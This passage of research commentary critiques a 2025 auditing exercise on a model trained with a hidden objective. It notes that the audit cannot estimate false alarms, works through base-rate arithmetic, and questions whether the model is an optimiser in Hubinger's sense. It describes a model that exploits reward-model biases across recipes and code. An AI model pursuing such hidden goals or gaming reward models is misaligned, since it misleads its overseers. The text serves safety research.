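A positive finding is also harder to interpret. The teams in the 2025 exercise examined only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors report a hidden objective in a model that has none. Suppose an audit detects 75% of hidden objectives but also raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. If 20 of 1,000 ordinary models have a hidden objective, the audit would find 15 of them and raise 98 false alarms. To estimate the false alarm rate, researchers would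 have to include models without a planted objective and not tell the auditors which ones they are.

The exercise also did not establish that the model is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Its developers knew what they had trained it to do, and its behaviour on new biases shows that the training generalised. But a model could behave this way because it had learned a broad habit of doing whatever reward models are said to rate highly, without searching through options or storing an objective in one place. To show that it has such an objective, researchers would have to find a representation of what reward models rate highly, change it, and see the model's behaviour change to match across recipes, computer code and every other subject where it had exploited a bias.
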